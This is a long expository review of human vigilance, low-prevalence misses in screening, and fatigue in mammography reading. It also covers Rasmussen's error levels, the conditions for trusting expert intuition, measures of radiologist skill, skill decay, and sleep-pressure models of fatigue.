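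McCarley and Yamani found that 99 young adults had a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more frequent lapses in the last part of a visual watch than in the first. A year later, Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, fitted psychometric curves to existing data from 553 people who had taken a different test. The changes in criterion and lapses appeared again, but the loss of sensitivity did not. Román-Caballero and colleagues suggest that people in the original task had to hold a standard in memory, and that this memory may have become less accurate while their eyesight did not get worse. Their explanation fits Parasuraman's finding that sensitivity falls when a task relies on memory.

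The changes can also be too small to matter much. Gyles and colleagues had 180 people act as cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, for 12 minutes, they saw four new three-digit numbers and had to judge whether together they indicated malicious activity. Between the first four minutes and the last four, lapses rose from about 5% of trials to 7%, and the chance of guessing "yes" during a lapse fell from 70% to 56%. According to the formula, a person would report an unmistakable signal 98.5% of the time at the start and 96.9% at the end. The random error in people's judgements also shrank, which partly offset the lapses. The actual hit rate fell by about one percentage point, which was not clear evidence of a decline.

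Twelve minutes is a short watch, but the same laboratory had found clear declines in visual tasks with the same share of signals. Time on task may therefore impair reading figures less than spotting faint marks. But earlier studies with numbers and letters gave very inconsistent results, and some found that detection improved.

### Why would performance decline?

One theory is that watching is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. In several studies, detection declined more steeply when the task was more demanding. Fraulini and colleagues also cite evidence that blood flow to parts of the brain slows as a watch goes on, especially in tasks that place demands on memory. It is unclear whether the slower flow causes disengagement or results from it. The theory also does not easily explain Mackworth's telephone call, which restored detections even though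 a phone conversation demands attention too.

Other psychologists think people miss signals because they have too little to do, so they get bored and their thoughts drift. People report more off-task thoughts as a watch continues, and making the task more varied can improve their performance. In 2011 Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras reported that people kept up their performance better if they occasionally switched to a second task, although William Helton and Paul Russell argued a year later that such breaks may not help. Boredom does not explain why harder tasks sometimes produce steeper declines. Performance may suffer when mental load is either too low or too high. One study found declines at both extremes but none in between, although Hemmerich and colleagues note that other work has not always reproduced this.

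In 2015 Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed that people's attentional resources stay constant during a watch, but people gradually lose control over how they use them. More and more attention then goes to daydreaming, which the theory holds is the mind's default state. The opportunity-cost model, which Robert Kurzban and colleagues published in 2013, may explain this loss of control. In that model, people weigh, often unconsciously, the benefit of continuing a task against the value of whatever else they could do with the same attention. When nothing happens for an hour, the benefit looks small, and continuing to watch takes more and more effort. This could explain why feedback helps even without rest, since it gives people a reason to care about the next signal. Hemmerich and colleagues say the 2015 theory has some early support but little testing.

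Learning how rare signals are can explain why observers become more cautious, without any of these theories. In 1978 A. Craig re-examined 30 published studies and found that observers tend to start by reporting more signals than there are. As they learn the true rate, they report fewer, until the number of reports roughly matches the number of signals.

The theories imply different remedies. If mental resources run out, the watcher needs rest. If the mind has wandered, a change of activity might help as much. If people are only adjusting to how rare the signals are, neither remedy addresses the cause, and telling them how serious a miss is may make more sense.

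*The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single theory will explain all the findings and that several causes often act together, to degrees that vary with the situation. It accepts that an apparent loss of sensitivity can be a measurement artefact but considers Thomson's complete rejection of such losses unwarranted. Hemmerich and colleagues also find no unified theory, and they add that the familiar curve, steep at first and then flatter, describes group averages but rarely fits individuals well. A manager therefore cannot assume that any particular operator will start to fail at 30 minutes.

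### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when the watch is short. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for tools in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

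In a study published in 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found the same effect in expert radiologists. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. The radiologists' skill and the images were the same, so neither explains most of the gap, although the radiologists in the later session also knew they were being tested.

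Greater caution is a reasonable response to rarity, at least for someone who only wants to make as few errors as possible. If a share p of the items contain a target, that person should set the criterion at:

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

The table shows what would happen to an observer with a d′ of 2.

| Items with a target | Best criterion (c) | Targets missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% |
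| 10% | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% |

In a batch of 1,000 items, 10 of which contain a target, this observer misses nine targets and raises a false alarm about once every two batches. With the criterion at zero, the observer would miss only one or two targets per batch but raise about 157 false alarms. The strict criterion produces far fewer total errors, but it would be disastrous in an airport, where missing a bomb is much worse than searching a bag unnecessarily. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion when 1% of items contain a target is zero again. The people in Wolfe's experiments missed far fewer rare targets than they would have if they had followed the formula, so they clearly either did not treat all errors as equally bad or did not adjust fully to how rare the targets were.

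The formula also treats each picture as a single piece of evidence, but a person looks at a suitcase or a mammogram one part at a time. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert's 2010 multiple-decision model therefore has two thresholds. One sets how much evidence the searcher needs in a part of the image to report a target. The other sets how long the searcher keeps moving on to other parts before answering "no target". When targets are rare, people demand more evidence for each suspicious object and give up sooner, but their ability to tell a target from a harmless object stays about the same.

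A person who stops searching early can miss a target without ever having looked at it. More training in what a weapon looks like would not help with that kind of miss. It is a failure of availability, but one the searcher chooses by stopping while there is still time to look.

### Do experts get worse at real work?

Almost all the evidence on long watches comes from laboratories, where a missed signal harms nobody. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decline in detection is largely a product of the experiments, because researchers impose a tedious watch that nobody would choose. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found only four earlier studies of real work. A brief Royal Air Force report from 1944 described a drop in detections after 30 minutes for operators looking for submarines and after 45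 minutes for those looking for aircraft. A later study of 16 radar operators found no decline, and a study of baggage screeners found no difference between people who worked for 20 minutes and people who could work for up to an hour. The fourth study, of mammograms in Norway, had more mixed results.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used records from 46 English screening centres, where 360 experts examined the mammograms of 1,069,566 women. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of these women. In another 2,046, symptoms revealed a cancer within three years, so the researchers could also count misses. They measured time on task by how many women's mammograms the expert had read since last pausing for at least 20 minutes.

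| Position since the last break | Women recalled for tests | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th woman | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th woman | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

The experts read faster and recalled fewer women as a session went on, but the share of cancers they detected (sensitivity) did not change significantly. Most would need more than two hours to read 200 cases. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates would mean 28,400 unnecessary recalls.

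The lack of a significant change does not prove that detection stayed the same. Every five extra cases multiplied the estimated odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, that compounds to a fall of about 8% in the odds, with an interval from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of 3%. This rules out the steepest of the laboratory declines, but not a gentler one like the drop from 85% to 75% in the vigilance curves.

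Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe the readers as becoming more accurate, but the pattern looks much like the one Broadbent and Gregory described in the 1960s, with a stricter criterion and no change in d′. In the laboratory, this shift reduces detections. In the English clinics, few detections, if any, seem to have been lost, probably because readers began each session by recalling women with very slight signs, few of whom had cancer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain the changes with the multiple-decision model, in which readers demand more evidence and stop searching sooner as the session continues. They suggest that experts take in so much at first glance that they can shorten the rest of the search without missing much.

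On this account, breaks have a drawback, because even a short one partly undoes the change in criterion. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day and 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, had already found a similar effect at a single centre, where seven readers recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

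### Could something else explain the result?

The women whose mammograms were read early in a session might have differed from those whose mammograms were read later. The English data came from a trial in which two experts read each woman's mammograms separately. The two experts normally read them in batches of 30 to 50 and in the same order, so, as *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* explains, any loss of vigilance would affect both readings of the same women. The trial reversed the order for one expert, in the hope that one would be fresh when the other was not. This did not increase the number of cancers detected, but it made it possible for the later analysis to check whether the women differed.

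One expert read each batch of mammograms in the normal order and another read it in reverse, and both recalled fewer women and read faster as they went on. If the more suspicious mammograms had simply come first, the expert reading in reverse would have recalled more women as the batch went on. The cause must therefore lie in the experts or their circumstances.

The researchers repeated the analysis using only sessions of at least a given length, so that the same people supplied the early and late cases, and found the same pattern each time. Without this restriction, experts who read long sessions would supply most of the late cases, and if they were faster and recalled fewer women to begin with, it would look as if everybody changed. But experts could take a break when they felt tired, so the long sessions come from people who felt able to continue. The result applies to experts who choose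 their own reading hours and may not apply to an imposed shift of the same length.

Self-pacing probably helps in other ways too. A double jump of Mackworth's pointer was over in a moment, so a participant who was daydreaming had no second chance to see it. A mammogram stays on the screen until the expert has finished with it, so an expert whose attention lapses briefly loses time but may still detect the abnormality. Broadbent had concluded by 1971 that detections do not decline when signals stay in view. The expert can also spend longer on a difficult case.

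Performance can still decline over a long watch when signals stay in view. In the late 1970s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested 52 people on a simulated air traffic display that always showed 16 aircraft or other targets. Ten times every half hour, some of the letters or numbers on the display changed. Over two hours, people took longer and longer to notice the changes. Performance can also decline when people work at their own pace. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who did so, there was little sign of a decline at low and medium workloads, but performance declined when the workload was high.

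### The Norwegian difference

The Norwegian study covered 610,104 women and 148 radiologists. Over the first 100 cases in a session, false alarms fell by about 10 per 1,000 women, or 19%. Cancers detected also fell by 0.2 per 1,000, or 5%, a small but statistically significant change. The study did not include cancers the radiologists missed, so the share detected is unknown. It was also observational, and radiologists may have set difficult cases aside for later.

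Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that both groups of readers became more cautious, but that the Norwegians were working at a point where extra caution means missing more cancers. Norwegian readers also spent less time on each case to begin with, and the Norwegian researchers attributed 17% of the fall in detected cancers to faster reading.

The two studies may not disagree by much. Compounded over 100 cases, the English estimate is a fall of about 4% in the odds of detecting a cancer, close to the Norwegian 5%. The English interval includes both no change and a fall of more than 10%. Both sets of data are therefore compatible with a small loss of detections in long sessions, alongside a much larger and better-established fall in false alarms.

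Rules on breaks have often relied on the laboratory results. European regulations limit baggage screeners to around 20 minutes of looking at images without a break, and English guidance for cervical screening called for a break every 10 to 15 minutes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting mammogram readers read up to 200 cases in a row, with few interruptions, and take breaks when they want. They expect this to carry over best to other self-paced work in radiology and pathology. For a radar operator who has to catch a brief signal on a screen that cannot be paused, the evidence still supports Mackworth's half-hour limit more than a free choice of hours.

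## What does skill change, and when can it be trusted?

Skill changes how well a person does a task and how much attention the task needs. The English mammogram readers sped up during long sessions without missing many more cancers, probably because practice had taught them where to look and what to ignore. A trainee who hurried as much would presumably do much worse. Experienced operators also make different errors from beginners.

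### Skills, rules and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) describes three levels at which people control their actions. Skill-based behaviour, such as riding a bicycle, is smooth and needs no conscious attention. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which may come from experience, a colleague or a written procedure. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person has to use an understanding of the system to work out what is happening and make a plan.

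Rasmussen's example is a flowmeter, a dial that shows how fast liquid is moving through a pipe. An operator holding the flow at a set value follows the needle and corrects small deviations without thinking. If the needle shows flow when the valve is closed, the operator applies a familiar rule and recalibrates the meter. If it still shows flow after that, the operator has no familiar rule left to apply and has to think about the pipe itself, which could be leaking.

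The psychologist James Reason later matched types of error to these levels, as Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) explains. Slips and lapses belong to the skill-based level, and mistakes to the other two. In a slip, the person intends the right action but does something else. A lapse, in Reason's sense, is a forgotten step, unlike the lapses of vigilance research. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the plan was wrong.

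In the flowmeter example, an operator who means to close one valve but turns the one beside it has made a slip. Forgetting to reopen the valve after recalibrating is a lapse. An operator who keeps recalibrating while liquid pours from a cracked pipe has made a rule-based mistake, applying a sound rule for faulty meters to a different problem. An operator who suspects a leak but shuts off the wrong section after misremembering the pipe layout has made a knowledge-based mistake.

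The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how hard it can be to move from rules to reasoning. In testimony to Congress quoted by Rasmussen, one operator described reading a high level on a gauge as too much water, following the interpretation in the emergency procedure. The reactor was actually losing water through a valve that had stuck open. Another operator described the crew's search for the right procedure and said that it had not been written.

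Practice prevents many mistakes. An operator who has traced a leak before has a rule for the next one, and doesn't need to work the problem out under pressure. But slips and lapses occur in actions that people already know well, so more of the same practice does little to prevent them. It may even make them more likely, since an action that needs no attention can continue while the operator thinks about something else. In the experiments by Altmann and colleagues, people lost their place after interruptions, and a checklist would probably have helped them more than extra training.

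An error in reasoning doesn't prove that the operator lacked knowledge. Chris Johnson's teaching notes at the University of Glasgow list workload among the sources of knowledge-based errors, alongside incomplete or incorrect knowledge. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault takes a lot of attention, and an operator who is also answering alarms may not have enough.

The levels are also hard to tell apart in practice. In the 1980s, nuclear engineers built a model of how quickly control-room crews respond to a fault, with a separate curve for each of Rasmussen's levels. Tests in plant simulators only partly confirmed its assumptions. The handbook for SPAR-H, a US method of estimating the chance of human error, cites simulator evidence that the levels are difficult to separate. Rasmussen had already written that the boundary between skills and rules depends on the person's training and attention, and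 that the levels interact.

A crew can pass through all three levels within a few minutes, so a single label for the whole event may not mean much. In 2016 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* instead sorted failures by whether they arise in noticing, understanding, deciding, acting or teamwork. Rasmussen's levels are still useful for choosing a remedy, if someone can find out what the operator was trying to do.

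### How experts decide

Much of what experts do looks like rule-based behaviour with a very large stock of rules. In the 1980s Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how commanders of firefighting companies make good decisions when they have no time to compare options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, which was all they needed, although the researchers had expected them to weigh two (Kahneman and Klein, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, 2009).

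Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. The commander recognises the fire as a familiar type, a plausible action comes to mind, and the commander imagines carrying it out in this building. If it seems likely to work, the commander does it. If there is a problem, the commander tries to adjust the plan, and moves on to another option only if that fails. The first step is fast and automatic, but imagining the outcome takes effort, so even an expert needs some attention to spare.

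Chess masters also rely on recognising patterns. William Chase and Herbert Simon estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 of them, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. Weaker players often never consider the best move. Simon concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

Experts often can't say what they have recognised. In one study, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and compiled a list of warning signs. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A second group of nurses confirmed the list, which became the basis of a training programme.

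These studies are better at explaining how experts decide than at measuring how often they are right. Researchers in Klein's tradition mostly identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, because performance scores are seldom available. Colleagues may well know which commanders are good at putting out fires, but they will find it harder to judge skills whose results nobody sees.

### What a radiologist sees at a glance

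Researchers can score recognition more directly with medical images. In 1975 Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed ten radiologists a set of chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, for a fifth of a second each. This was too short for them to move their eyes around the image, but they still identified 70% of the abnormal X-rays. With unlimited time they identified 97%.

Karla Evans and colleagues tested a similar ability in 2013 with subtler abnormalities. Radiologists who saw mammograms for a quarter of a second to two seconds could tell abnormal from normal ones with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1. People without the training scored about 0.25, which was not reliably better than guessing. But the radiologists did no better than chance at marking where the abnormality was, so an expert who can tell at a glance that something is wrong still has to search to find it.

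Experts also search differently from novices. They generally look at an abnormality sooner, and their eyes stop in fewer places (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019, *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*). Novices spend more time on conspicuous but irrelevant structures, such as the heart when they are looking for a lump in the lung. In one study of CT scans, senior and junior doctors were about equally good at finding lesions that stood out clearly, but the senior doctors were better at finding faint ones. A test of easy cases could therefore miss a real difference in skill.

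The advantage seems specific to the job. Radiologists were no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in the crowded pictures of the children's books, which suggests they have not become better at searching in general. Teaching the outward habits of a good search hasn't reliably worked. Students who learned to inspect chest X-rays in a fixed order covered more of the image but were no more accurate.

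Eye tracking can also help explain why a radiologist missed a lesion. The miss is called a search error if the radiologist never looked at the lesion, a recognition error if they looked too briefly to take in its features (less than half a second to a second, depending on the type of image), and a decision error if they looked for longer but still dismissed it. These categories are more informative than a hit rate, but they don't fully separate skill from attention. A radiologist may fail to look at part of an image because time was short, or because nobody had taught them that lesions occur there.

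Skilled radiologists still make many errors. Waite and colleagues put the error rate at about 33% for images that contain an abnormality, and say it has not improved in 70 years. In ordinary practice, where many images are normal, the rate is about 4%. Waite and colleagues suspect that hospitals are no better at selecting and training radiologists than they were in the 1940s. Another possible reason is that radiologists now read more images, and more complicated ones.

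### When experts judge badly

Other research has found much worse performance by experts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The predictions were about outcomes such as academic success and whether criminals would reoffend. The formulas used only some of the experts' information but were more accurate in almost every case. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons, mainly from psychology and medicine. The formulas were clearly better in 63, about equal in 65, and worse in only 8.

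Inconsistency is one of the main reasons skilled judgment can be inaccurate. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out a formula that imitated how they weighed the test's 11 scales. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used no information that the clinician lacked, but it always gave the same answer for the same scores, while people often judge the same case differently on different occasions.

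The standards also differed, because Klein compared firefighters with the best of their colleagues and Meehl compared clinicians with a formula. An experienced clinician could be better than a novice and still do worse than the formula, so the two lines of research contradict each other less than they seem to.

Whether skill can be trusted also depends on the occupation. In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed evidence on which professions develop expertise. Livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, grain inspectors and people who interpret aerial photographs did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly despite their experience. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and poor at others. For example, an auditor might be reliable on unpaid invoices but much less reliable on signs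 of fraud.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement and Klein the successes of experts, and they expected to disagree. After several years of discussion, they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the signs a person can observe are reliably related to what happens next. The person must also have enough opportunity to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

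Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. Burning buildings usually give some warning before they collapse, and commanders soon find out whether they were right. Picking stocks fails the first condition, because any public information that could predict a share's price should already have affected it. Long-range political forecasting fails it too. In a 15-year study, Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

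An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker players lose many hands they played well, but good play wins more often over time, so they can still learn. Experience also isn't enough without the right feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues without washing hands between patients, which gave them the disease and made every case seem to confirm the intuition.

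Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also hold that expertise requires immediate and accurate feedback, which is only possible if the task is predictable. Many reviewers don't get such feedback. A baggage screener who stops an innocent passenger learns of the error within minutes, but one who lets a weapon through may never find out. Years of such work could teach the screener to avoid false alarms but not much about avoiding misses.

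Kahneman and Klein conclude that formulas have a significant advantage over people in two very different kinds of environment. When the signs are only weakly related to the outcome, people have trouble detecting the relationship and applying it consistently. When the outcome is almost perfectly predictable, people know what to do but occasionally fail to pay attention, and more training would do little about that. Kahneman and Klein also want people to keep supervising any formula that replaces human judgement, since conditions may change.

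### Confidence and experience

People can't reliably tell when to trust their own judgment. Early in his career, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and the interviews gave him a strong sense of knowing how each candidate would perform. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he went on feeling just as sure about each new candidate.

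A wrong intuition comes to mind the same way as a right one, so people can't tell them apart by introspection. Confidence also depends on how well the evidence fits together, even when the evidence is weak. For example, three reports that repeat the same unreliable source will agree with each other, and that agreement can make a reader more confident than the source justifies.

Clinicians' confidence is only weakly related to their accuracy. In 2015 Deborah Miller and colleagues combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.15 between the two, so confidence accounted for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. In a 2013 study by Ashley Meyer and colleagues, 118 physicians diagnosed written cases. They were right about 55% of the time on the easier cases and 6% on the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

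Experience is not a much better guide to accuracy. In 2009, Paul Spengler and colleagues combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians and found that those with more experience or education were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a more experienced clinician would score higher than a less experienced one about 53 times in 100. This research and Miller's dealt largely with mental health, where feedback is slow and often unclear. Experience may well be a better guide in jobs with faster, clearer feedback.

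In other fields, too, long experience doesn't guarantee good performance. In 2005, Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues reviewed 62 evaluations of doctors' knowledge and quality of care. In 32 of them, doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure, and in only one did they do better on every measure. Many of the measures tested up-to-date knowledge and use of recommended treatments, so experienced doctors may have failed to keep up without becoming worse at recognising a disease. In an older simulator study for the NRC, nuclear operator crews with more combined experience responded faster, but the correlation was weak.

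These findings create a problem for research on expertise. Waite and colleagues point out that studies of radiologists usually infer expertise from job title, training and years of experience, because it is hard to measure directly. If some of the "experts" are no better than the "novices", comparing the two groups will understate the effect of real skill.

### Measuring skill directly

Measuring skill is fairly simple when someone can establish the right answer for every case. In *Development and validation of a high-resolution T2WI-based radiomic signature*, three radiologists judged whether 604 lymph nodes near rectal tumours were malignant, and pathology provided the right answers. The table's first two columns of figures come from the radiologists' results, and the formulas for d′ and c give the other two.

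| Radiologist | Malignant nodes identified | Benign nodes called malignant | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 37% | 16% | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Mid-career | 55% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Senior | 39% | 5% | 1.37 | 0.96 |

The mid-career radiologist identified by far the largest share of malignant nodes, but mainly by being readier to call a node malignant, and was hardly better than the junior radiologist at telling malignant from benign nodes. The senior radiologist's sensitivity (d′) was about twice that of either colleague, and their criterion was much stricter. There was only one radiologist at each career stage, so we can't generalize from these figures about the effects of experience.

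In everyday work, people usually get only partial feedback on their judgments. When a doctor diagnoses pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics, the patient normally gets better, and the doctor often can't tell afterwards whether the patient had pneumonia. The doctor learns only about missed cases, when untreated patients get worse and return.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) avoided this problem in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, using records of 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals. They counted a miss when a patient left without a diagnosis of pneumonia and returned with one within ten days. The choice of radiologist depended largely on who was available when the patient arrived, so about the same proportion of each radiologist's patients should have had pneumonia.

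Call that unknown share S. For each radiologist, the records give the diagnosis rate P and the miss rate M, both as shares of all patients. The remaining quantities are then:

real cases found = S − M

false positives = P − (S − M)

S is the same for everyone, so it cancels out when we compare radiologists. The table gives made-up figures for four radiologists who each see 1,000 patients.

| Radiologist | Diagnosed | Missed | Real cases found, compared with A | False positives, compared with A |
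|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5 | – | – |
| B | 120 | 15 | 10 fewer | 40 more |
| C | 85 | 20 | 15 fewer | 10 more |
| D | 70 | 10 | 5 fewer | 15 fewer |

B and C must be less skilled than A, because they find fewer real cases and raise more false alarms. No change of threshold could cause both. D is harder to judge, because D may be just as skilled as A but demand more evidence before diagnosing pneumonia.

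Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also had higher miss rates. If the radiologists had been equally skilled and differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more pneumonia would have missed less of it, so differences in skill must have been large. The radiologist at the 10th percentile for misses sent 0.2% of patients home with undiagnosed pneumonia, and the one at the 90th percentile sent 1.8%.

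Estimating skill and threshold separately required assumptions about how radiologists decide. The model works like signal detection theory, in which a radiologist forms a noisy impression of how ill each patient is and diagnoses pneumonia when that impression exceeds a threshold. Skill, measured as the correlation between impression and reality, averaged 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. On average, radiologists behaved as if a miss were 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in their decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

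When a miss is so much worse than a false alarm, a less skilled radiologist has good reason to use a lower threshold. A faint shadow is more likely to be a real case that the radiologist can't see clearly, so treating it is safer. Emergency clinicians interviewed for *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* described something similar, and one spoke of treating patients "to cover in case it is pneumonia". *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies* partly supports this. Residents (doctors still in training) suspected pneumonia in the right side of the chest more often than fully qualified radiologists did, but there was little difference on the left.

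A hospital that noticed these differences might order all its radiologists to diagnose pneumonia at the same rate. According to Chan and colleagues, this could do harm by forcing less skilled radiologists to use a threshold that is too strict for them. Improving skill could bring much larger gains.

The method depends on radiologists receiving similar patients. Across all the hospitals, patients differed slightly between radiologists who diagnosed a lot of pneumonia and those who diagnosed little, but the main results held in a subset of hospitals where these differences were negligible. Some patients probably caught pneumonia after their X-ray, but if radiologists have similar patients, this should add about the same number of apparent misses to each radiologist's record.

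The study's measure of skill also covers more than competence, because it measures accuracy on the job, where radiologists may be tired or in a hurry. The study suggests that effort contributes to skill, since the more skilled radiologists tended to write shorter reports but spend longer on them. Older radiologists and those who read more chest X-rays were also more skilled on average. Experience seems to help in this job, but these averages are weak evidence of how skilled any one radiologist is.

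A job may also require more than diagnosis. Currie and Macleod (2018) separated doctors' skill at performing procedures from their skill at deciding which patients need them, and found that patients did better when doctors' decisions responded more to the patient's medical condition. A test of technique would not reveal that a technically skilled surgeon could be operating on the wrong people.

### How quickly skill fades

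A test result also goes out of date. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles on how well people retain skills they don't use. There was almost no loss immediately after training (0.01 standard deviations of performance), but after more than a year without practice the loss was 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person by then performed worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training. These figures don't show what share of the skill was lost, because how much performance a standard deviation represents depends on the task.

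People lost less skill on physical tasks than on mental ones, and they lost less speed than accuracy. Someone who returns to reviewing after a year away might therefore work at nearly the old pace but make more errors, which a manager who only counts finished items would not notice.

Operators are most at risk of losing the skills they seldom need. A control-room crew adjusts flows every day but may go years without meeting a fault it trained for, and any skill that a machine has taken over can go unused in the same way. The 1998 averages cover too many kinds of task to determine how often a particular job needs refresher training. An employer could find out by retesting the same people after three and six months, with no practice in between.

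## What does fatigue do to performance and judgement?

Fatigue may come from sleep loss, the time of day or prolonged mental work. A tired operator usually performs normally again after enough sleep, whereas a faded skill takes practice to restore.

The causes of fatigue often coincide. At five in the morning, a nurse near the end of a night shift has probably been awake since the previous afternoon, is close to the low point of the body clock, and has been making decisions for hours. A break may relieve the fatigue from making decisions, but not the fatigue from being awake so long or from working at that hour.

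*Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* (Kayser, Puig and Estepp, 2022) uses "sleep deprivation" for at least one night with no sleep and "sleep restriction" for several nights in a row with too little. Restriction is more common in everyday life, but laboratories have mostly studied deprivation, because one night without sleep produces large effects and participants don't have to stay for weeks.

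### Sleep pressure and the body clock

In 1982 the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed that two processes determine when people sleep. Sleep pressure builds up while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The body clock runs on a cycle of about 24 hours, however long the person has been awake. In this two-process model, a person falls asleep when sleep pressure reaches an upper limit and wakes when it drops to a lower one. The body clock raises and lowers both limits over the day.

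Researchers also use the model to predict alertness, which should be lowest when sleep pressure is high and the body clock is near its low point, usually in the last hours of the night. This would explain why people who stay up all night often feel worse at 5 a.m. than at 10 a.m., even though they have been awake five hours longer by then.

On an ordinary day, people have been awake longer the later it gets, so the effects of time awake and time of day are hard to tell apart. Some experiments separate them by having people live on 28-hour days in dim light. The body clock can't adjust to such a long day and keeps to its own cycle, so over a few weeks researchers can test the same person at many combinations of time awake and body-clock time. Both affect performance, and the body clock's low point impairs people more when they have been awake for a long time.

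The usual equations put sleep pressure, S, on a scale from 0 to 1:

awake for t hours: S = 1 − (1 − S₀) e^(−t/18.2)

asleep for t hours: S = S₀ e^(−t/4.2)

Here S₀ is the pressure at the start of the period, and the constants 18.2 and 4.2, in hours, set how quickly it builds and falls. Someone who always sleeps for eight hours has a pressure of 0.62 at bedtime and 0.09 on waking. If they cut down to four hours a night, pressure at bedtime is 0.70 on the first late night and 0.76 on the second, then levels off at about 0.77. If performance depended only on sleep pressure and the body clock, it would stop getting worse after two or three days of short nights.

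### The psychomotor vigilance test

The standard way to measure the effect of sleep loss is the psychomotor vigilance test, which David Dinges and John Powell introduced in 1985. For ten minutes, the person watches a small display and presses a button as soon as a counter appears, which happens at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds. Researchers count any response slower than half a second as a lapse. (This is looser than the meaning of "lapse" in vigilance research, because someone who presses late may have processed the signal slowly without missing it altogether.)

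The test requires almost no skill, so people improve very little with practice. Researchers can therefore give it several times a day for weeks and attribute most of the change in scores to the person's state. Scores on a test of X-ray reading, by contrast, would depend on competence as well as fatigue.

Sleep loss slows responses in general and makes lapses more frequent. Kayser and colleagues describe a computer model in which fatigue lowers the value of each possible action. If no action's value passes a threshold, the person briefly does nothing.

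Lapses increase with fatigue, but Kayser and colleagues point out that they also increase when people are overloaded or bored, or when their minds wander. Physical signs can be just as ambiguous. People blink more when tired, but also when they have less to think about or are driving in simpler surroundings. A supervisor who sees more lapses or blinking would need to know how long the operator has slept and worked before blaming fatigue.

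### Two weeks of short nights

In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues published an experiment in which they randomly assigned 48 healthy adults to four groups. Three groups spent 4, 6 or 8 hours a night in bed for 14 nights, and the fourth went without sleep for three nights. The people with 4 or 6 hours in bed lapsed more and more often on the vigilance test as the days passed, with no sign of levelling off. By the end, they performed as poorly as people who had gone one or two nights without sleep.

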